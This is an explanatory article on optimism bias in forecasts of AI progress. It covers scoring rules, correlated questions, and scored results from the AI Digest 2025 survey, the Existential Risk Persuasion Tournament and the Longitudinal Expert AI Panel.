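# Optimism bias in forecasts of AI progress, and how contest rules, question framing and group discussion shift them

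## What counts as optimism in a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting the future of artificial intelligence with numbers and dates, such as the best system's score on a given test by December, the leading companies' revenue, or the year when machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people. Companies, governments and charities plan around such forecasts. In recent years, several organisations have run contests and surveys with questions specific enough to check against later events.

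Optimism bias in AI forecasting is a systematic tendency to expect progress to be faster or greater than it turns out to be, whether or not the forecaster wants that progress. People who follow AI closely have a reputation for this bias, and the reputation is much older than the contests that can test it.

### Where the suspicion came from

Staff at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had encountered the argument that current AI predictions should be discounted because the field has gone through repeated hype. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this argument for the organisation by reading several histories of AI and tracing many published predictions to their original sources.

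Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

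Other famous examples are weaker evidence of optimism than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but the surrounding passage argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Opinion in the field was also divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

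The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders, rather than human-level AI. The best-known collection of past AI forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against inflated expectations.

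Muehlhauser also distrusts that collection as evidence. Of its 65 forecasts, 46 come from three sources, which are the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Sceptics in the 1960s may have had less reason to publish a date. Claude Shannon, one who did write about the future, thought in 1963 that technological prophecies were usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. So the history gives good reason to check today's forecasters, but it is too thin to estimate from it how much to discount their forecasts.

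### Bias and its lookalikes

Identifying bias in forecasts requires comparing them with outcomes. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, a study of household finances, uses the strict definition of optimism bias, which is the difference between what a person expected and what then happened to them. Psychologists usually mean something narrower by optimism, which *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* describes as overestimating the chance of good events and underestimating the chance of bad ones. In AI forecasting, optimism means expecting faster progress than actually occurs, whether or not the forecaster welcomes it. Someone who dreads human-level AI and expects it in 2028 has still been too optimistic if it arrives in 2040.

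Wishful thinking is therefore a possible cause of the bias rather than part of its definition. Even in ordinary life, the link between wanting and expecting is hard to establish. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports no overall group-level relationship between an event's desirability and how participants rated their own chances of it compared with other people's. For AI the link looks weaker still. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Hope is a poor explanation for those dates, although someone who wants others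 to take a danger seriously may have a different motive for naming an early date.

Overconfidence means that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow, and bias means that their errors tend to fall in one direction. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and if their 80% ranges contain the outcome about as often. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is, and describe the aim as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only half of the outcomes is overconfident, but has no bias in either direction if the misses fall evenly above and below.

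A single missed forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster was at fault. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten, and 70% was still the right forecast when it does. A run of successes can also mislead. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of occurring each year. It would happen once in fifty years on average, and until then anyone who ignored the risk would build up a better record than someone who kept forecasting 2%.

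### What a forecast looks like and how a question resolves

Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. They answer questions about a quantity or a date with either a point estimate or a median and a range around it. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. An 80% range usually leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above.

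The resolution is the recorded outcome against which a forecast is scored, and it depends a good deal on the question's detailed rules. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the rules for the AI Digest survey. One question was about the best score by 31 December 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 500 real software problems. The organisers accepted only results from a single attempt at each problem, which ruled out the 71.7% reported for OpenAI's o3 model because it was the best of five attempts.

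The baselines given to forecasters can also be wrong. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, was 35%, unaware that US government testers had already measured 45%. Outcomes in these contests also depend partly on someone's judgement. Four questions used OpenAI's published risk ratings, but the company replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave two of the four unresolved. In the final tally, which Epoch AI published, one of those two counted as a yes and only the other remained unresolved.

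### Three scores

The Brier score for a probability forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so Brier scores from different publications are not always comparable.

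The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A 1% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.98 under the Brier rule, close to the maximum of 1, but 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, which has no maximum.

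Absolute error is the distance between a point estimate and the outcome. Someone who predicts a benchmark score of 60% when the best system reaches 75% is off by 15 points.

Both the Brier and the logarithmic score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting true beliefs. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

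q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report does not affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. If a forecaster's belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

Some scoring rules look sensible but reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score is improper in this way. The score is the probability the forecaster placed on what happened, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.58 by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%. A contest that used this rule would encourage forecasters to overstate their certainty.

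Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of proper scoring to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit the logarithmic score to Good in 1952 and the first clear statement of properness to John McCarthy in 1956. Good later expected the intelligence explosion in 1978, and McCarthy helped to found AI as a field.

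A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe only if they care solely about their expected score. A prize for first place, for example, changes that incentive.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that scoring point forecasts by absolute error rewards reporting the median, while scoring them by squared error rewards reporting the mean. The two can be far apart when the distribution is skewed. If a company's revenue is equally likely to be $20 billion, $30 billion or $100 billion, the median is $30 billion and the mean is $50 billion. A forecaster who always reports honest medians on questions like this will be far too low on average, even though the forecasts are too low no more often than they are too high.

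Someone who chooses the error measure after seeing the outcomes can make an optimist or a pessimist look like the best forecaster. Gneiting shows this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean, an "optimist" always says 5, and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician wins easily by squared error. By absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. If the error is divided by the forecast, the optimist beats them both.

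None of these scores can show bias by itself, because each discards the direction of the error. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for direction using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts. For each resolved question, Prieto found the percentile of the combined forecast at which the true value fell, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd is unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch at the slow end, the crowd was too optimistic; if they bunch at both ends, it was overconfident. Prieto found no bias across the tournament as a whole, but only because opposite errors on different kinds of question offset each other.

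### Why twenty questions may be only four

Even when errors clearly fall in the same direction, they can be weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because outcomes in AI share causes. A new training method can raise mathematics and programming scores in the same month, and a chip shortage could hold both back. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of capability. A forecaster who misjudged that level would miss on all five in the same direction.

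Metaculus names AI progress as an example of a contest topic whose questions are correlated by design, and warns that treating them as independent overstates the significance of the results. It gives the example of 15 questions on which countries would confirm a strain of mpox. Many would resolve yes if the virus spread, and most would resolve no if it stayed contained, so the set is worth more than one question but much less than 15. For N logically related questions, Metaculus proposes a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) each, so three questions count as 1.5 in total and twenty count as about 4.2. The platform admits that the right weight is often a matter of judgement, but the choice can affect rankings. When its staff reweighted the questions in a tournament for forecasting bots, one bot rose from 13th place to 6th and another fell from 18th to 36th.

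A standard statistical formula leads to a similar conclusion. If every pair of n results has correlation ρ, they carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With a modest correlation of 0.2, twenty questions are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones and a thousand to just under five, so asking more questions about the same year barely helps.

Suppose forecasters guess too high on 15 of 20 questions. If the questions were independent and the forecasters unbiased, they would guess too high on 15 or more about 2% of the time, which most researchers would accept as evidence of bias. But if the questions are so correlated that they amount to only four independent tests, the equivalent result is three or more out of four, which would happen by chance 31% of the time.

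Recruiting more forecasters does not solve the problem either, since four hundred people who answer the same question all face the same outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests how well AI systems forecast, acknowledges that its statistics assume independent questions, but says that drawing them from many subjects makes this somewhat less of a concern. A contest with questions only about AI lacks that variety. Better evidence of a lasting bias has to come from several years, ideally including some in which progress was slower than people expected.

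### Whose forecasts

Five groups supply most of the forecasts that can now be scored. Close followers are people of any profession who track AI news and research and choose to enter AI forecasting surveys. In the AI Digest survey, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Organisers recruit domain experts for their professional knowledge of the subject. Superforecasters were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and may know little about AI. Company leaders see AI systems before release and also have products and shares to sell. The public's forecasts come mostly from opinion polls.

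The groups of forecasters overlap, and the samples can be tiny. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* separates the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest on threats to humanity, into superforecasters, experts of all kinds and AI domain experts. It has answers on the date of human-level AI from about thirty superforecasters but only five AI experts, so the AI experts' median is one person's answer.

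## A scored contest among people who follow AI closely: the AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely are the main group suspected of optimism, and AI Digest's survey for 2025 provides a scored record of their forecasts. At the end of 2024, commentators were arguing about whether AI progress was hitting a wall. AI Digest worked with two researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on eleven questions about where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. Binksmith and colleagues organised the survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents could skip any question, and many did. The first benchmark question received 380 forecasts and the revenue question received 317.

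### The entrants and the leaderboard

The organisers recruited mostly through X and AI Digest's newsletter, which reach people who already follow the subject. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. They may not all have had the same milestone in mind. Epoch AI describes HLMI as covering every task, apparently including physical work by robots, but the question Binksmith and colleagues reproduce is about every cognitive task. The dates are early under either definition, and Epoch AI thinks the group was probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

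The contest seems to have involved no money. The entry page, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, offered good scorers a possible place on a leaderboard and mentioned no prize. The organisers kept answers private by default and listed entrants under a random identifier unless they asked to be named. Entrants therefore had little reason to report anything but their honest median, although those who chose to be named had a reputation to consider.

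The leaderboard ranks 413 people, with scores from about −6 to 2 (higher is better). Later entrants had an advantage because on 20 December, about three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher reported scores in mathematics and programming. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) therefore ranks the 138 people who forecast before the announcement separately from the 275 who forecast after it. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

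### Forecast gains and actual gains

Five of the questions were about benchmarks with some bearing on whether AI can do AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, which tests AI systems. An AI scores 0 if its solution performs as well as the starting code it was given, and 1 if it performs as well as an engineer's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and Cybench tests hacking. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

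Another four questions were about whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise. The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last question was about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls. According to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction market that copied the question, the outcome was to be the average of the latest four monthly polls.

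The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the median forecast and the outcome. The last two columns measure each from the starting figure, which for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath is the score OpenAI reported for o3.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
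| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 points | 16.7 points |
| OpenAI risk level: cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of medium | Medium | – | – |
| OpenAI risk level: model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of medium | Medium | – | – |
| OpenAI risk level: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% chance of high | High | – | – |
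| OpenAI risk level: persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of high | Unresolved | – | – |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.55 points | 0.18 points |

Respondents' forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

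Some forecast errors look larger when measured as gains rather than as final scores. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only 7 points too high, but respondents expected a gain nearly 1.8 times the real one when measured from o3's 71.7%, which the organisers did not accept as a valid result. Measured from the 55% that respondents first saw, the expected gain was about 1.3 times the real one. On Cybench the median respondent expected 57% of the gain that occurred, and on revenue 44%. The expected rise in public concern was nearly nine times the actual rise, although both rises were tiny.

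Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% and judged the forecast fairly close. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which makes the forecast 12.6 points too low, a bigger miss than on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing OSWorld scores over time is rough anyway, because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of them rely on live web data.

The RE-Bench result is also uncertain. It is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. If so, the median forecast was too low.

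The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by chance, because some people answered before o3 was announced and others after. Before o3, the best score was 2%, and the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was so low that o3's reported 24% passed it before the end of 2024. The later group's median was too high, by about 10% according to Epoch AI. Pooling the two groups gives the 40% in the table, which was more accurate than either group's median.

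Three of the four risk ratings rose. The median probabilities for those three were 60%, 65% and 30%, which give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the probabilities were right and the ratings moved independently, all three would rise about 12% of the time. But they probably aren't independent, since a more capable model can push up several ratings together, so this is at most a weak sign that respondents' probabilities were too low.

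### Why respondents missed

Respondents could add a written explanation to each forecast, and some did. Epoch AI read these for the questions with the largest errors.

Some respondents wrote that the Cybench tasks seemed hard, without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about progress because a high hacking score might attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published one. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, the company had rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39, or 82%, as shown in the table. An outdated starting score probably also lowered the forecasts.

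The risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could reach "high" if a model either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI agrees. They also doubted that models would help novices much, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the second condition. Anyone who thought mainly about the first, harder condition would have underestimated the probability of a "high" rating.

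Revenue was the biggest surprise, and Epoch AI considers three possible reasons. The first is that respondents confused annualised revenue in December with total revenue for 2025, which would be much lower. Of the respondents' 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. The organisers had also given the starting figure in annualised form, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have got an annualised figure, even if they misread the question.

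An outdated starting figure explains more of the miss. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The rest of the miss arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, much faster than they thought likely. OpenAI also underestimated its 2025 revenue. The survey materials mentioned its September 2024 projection of $11.6 billion for the year.

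Respondents gave mostly sensible reasons for their high SWE-bench Verified forecasts. They pointed out that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that companies work hard to improve this score, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI broadly agrees with them and finds the lower outcome slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty problems capped the score near 80%, because other analyses estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and in its own tests 87% were solved by at least one model. A single miss of 7 points gives the group little reason to change its methods.

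A few respondents forecast more than 5% for public concern because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to draw the public's attention. The median forecast of 2% still implied that technology would worry as many Americans as education or crime did in April 2025. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply chose a small round number. It also sees the result as an example of technologists overestimating how much their technology matters to other people, a fault economists often find in them.

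### Cotra's third place

Cotra came third, but her account of her entry shows that a high rank did not mean accurate forecasts on every question. She entered on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 soon raised the top score. She was also somewhat too high on public concern. Her revenue forecast was too low, at about $17 billion against an outcome she gives as $30.5 billion.

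She had misread the question as being about total revenue for 2025, which did come close to $17 billion. At first this seemed to explain the miss. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure of $4.5 billion by a growth rate, so the misreading probably made no difference. Her forecast implies growth of about 3.8 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, still about a fifth too low.

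Cotra's errors run against what she calls the conventional wisdom, that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She thinks she made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she did not register clear predictions then. Her third place shows only how she did relative to other entrants, since her forecast of $17 billion was far too low but still closer than the median.

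Lifland reports results for three AI Futures Project staff, including some of the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and they also did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, or 8th among those who forecast before o3. They gained most on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median respondent expected. Each did worst on a benchmark where he expected too much progress, SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two.

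### Early and late expectations of HLMI

In Epoch AI's comparison, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored only slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. The early group should have done worse if expecting HLMI soon were a symptom of general over-optimism, and it did tend to make higher benchmark forecasts. Its mean score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the later group, and the medians were 0.023 and 0.088. These gaps are small on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference in means at least this large would turn up 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

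The test is fairly weak evidence that the groups are equally good, because it covers only five outcomes from one year, and a slower 2025 would have favoured the group with later dates. It also leaves out revenue, the question where higher forecasts would have helped most.

Lifland notes that forecasters who were about right on benchmarks also had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would naively suggest that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as well, which weakens that inference. Some of them may expect the same scores but consider them weaker evidence about HLMI. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away. Even accurate benchmark forecasts for a single year can't settle that disagreement.

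### One self-selected group in one year

The respondents chose to enter, so their medians can't represent AI professionals in general. But this self-selection helps test whether people who follow AI closely are too optimistic. Most respondents expect HLMI within 5 to 15 years, so they ought to overestimate progress if anyone does. In 2025 they clearly overestimated results on one benchmark and the level of public concern. However, they predicted less than half of the growth in revenue, which is probably the best of these measures of whether people find AI worth paying for. This counts against the simple suspicion that close followers expect too much of everything.

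The survey can't show that the entrants' judgement is sound in general. A group of optimists will look well calibrated in any year when progress is fast. Two-thirds of the ranked entrants also answered after the o3 announcement, which was major news about what to expect in 2025. If the organisers had closed the survey on 19 December, the median for FrontierMath would have been at least 16 points too low.

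Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to a much smaller crowd, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on who answers and when. In February 2025, between 7 and 15 people had answered each question. Their combined forecast for FrontierMath was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. Their forecasts for RE-Bench (1.25) and SWE-bench Verified (89.3%) were also too high. They were more accurate than the AI Digest respondents on OSWorld (70.8%) and Cybench (70.3%), but made almost the same mistake on revenue, forecasting $16.3 billion. One or two new participants can change the combined forecast of such a small crowd considerably, but the revenue error, at least, was not unique to AI Digest's readers.

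About a third of the respondents to each question also gave an 80% range. In Epoch AI's combined counts for the seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. The share varied widely by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue, which is well below 80%.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI improves people's work ("uplift"). The forecasts are for 31 December 2026, so nobody can score them yet.

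Some of the new measures should depend less on a single test than those for 2025. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Another is how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* sets out the calculation. The organisers take the models that set a new record on release during a twelve-month period, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against the date, and divide ln 2 by the slope. A steady rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours in a year would mean a doubling about every 5.2 months. Fitting a line to several models makes the result depend less on one lucky or badly measured score.

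The organisers also count an AI system's result only if the computing power costs no more than paying a person to do the same work equally well. One of the 2026 questions, on public opinion, uses a YouGov poll in which Americans weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks. According to a comment on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, the last poll result before the survey had those who saw mainly drawbacks ahead of those who saw mainly benefits by 11 percentage points.

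Cotra published forecasts on several of the same measures in January 2026. Her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and ten months of the year remained. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

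Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, compared with a record of 154 in January. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 62% chance of 170 or more. This suggests that her median was not too high, although the traders' estimate is also a forecast.

Cotra forecast revenue of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annualised revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for the most advanced models. The three companies in her forecast may therefore have been close to $110 billion by the middle of the year. Their totals are not quite comparable, because when customers buy access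 through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

Cotra also predicted that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. This was one of five tasks she thought AI would probably still be unable to do, and she expected to be wrong about roughly one of them. Five months before the deadline, she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that she had decided this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

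## Expert panels and superforecasters scored against outcomes

The participants in AI Digest's survey were self-selected, and most already expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruits domain experts and superforecasters. On the AI questions that have resolved so far, the superforecasters have mostly done worse than the experts. If following AI closely makes people expect too much, the superforecasters should have done better, since most of them are outsiders to the field.

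### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament the institute held from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part revised their forecasts over four stages of discussion. The organisers encouraged persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

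By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, this is the chance that an AI system would win gold as early as July 2025. For a benchmark, any exact score is very unlikely, so the figure only makes sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. An unbiased forecaster's probabilities should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would exceed the forecast about as often as it fell short.

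| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. The outcomes are probably correlated, which would raise that chance, but it could not exceed 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely outcome. The corresponding figures for the experts are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. These are group figures rather than any one person's beliefs, but the superforecasters' record on AI is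 poor however closely the questions are related.

The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024, the medians were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts' median was sixty times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

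On all these questions the experts forecast more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found nearly identical overall accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

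Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The rules' good overall score therefore doesn't show that a straight-line trend would have predicted AI's results in mathematics.

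The experts' better record on AI benchmarks does not show whose long-term views are right. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One broader question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

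### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The superforecasters either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, or did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open.

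The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They disagreed widely with one another, but the median forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were similar. Nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed some of its forecasts after about a year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The table combines his figures with those in the panel's own reports. The forecasts are medians.

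| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | By the end of 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | For the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | For the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
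| Work assisted by generative AI | For the end of 2025: about 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

FrontierMath allows a direct comparison between the close followers who entered AI Digest's survey and LEAP's recruited forecasters. The AI Digest entrants' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7% according to Epoch AI and 40% according to Todd. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The self-selected entrants therefore expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than most of the panel expected by the end of 2026, and they were right. The comparison may somewhat favor the entrants, because o3's reported 24% had just made news when most of them answered, and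 the LEAP panel may have had a lower starting score in mind.

Experts' forecasts of progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, went out of date almost at once. The experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved 33% of the latest problems, which was the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. The institute treats 33% as a lower bound on the final result, and Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the latest hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. Even so, the forecast for 2026 amounted to only about two problems.

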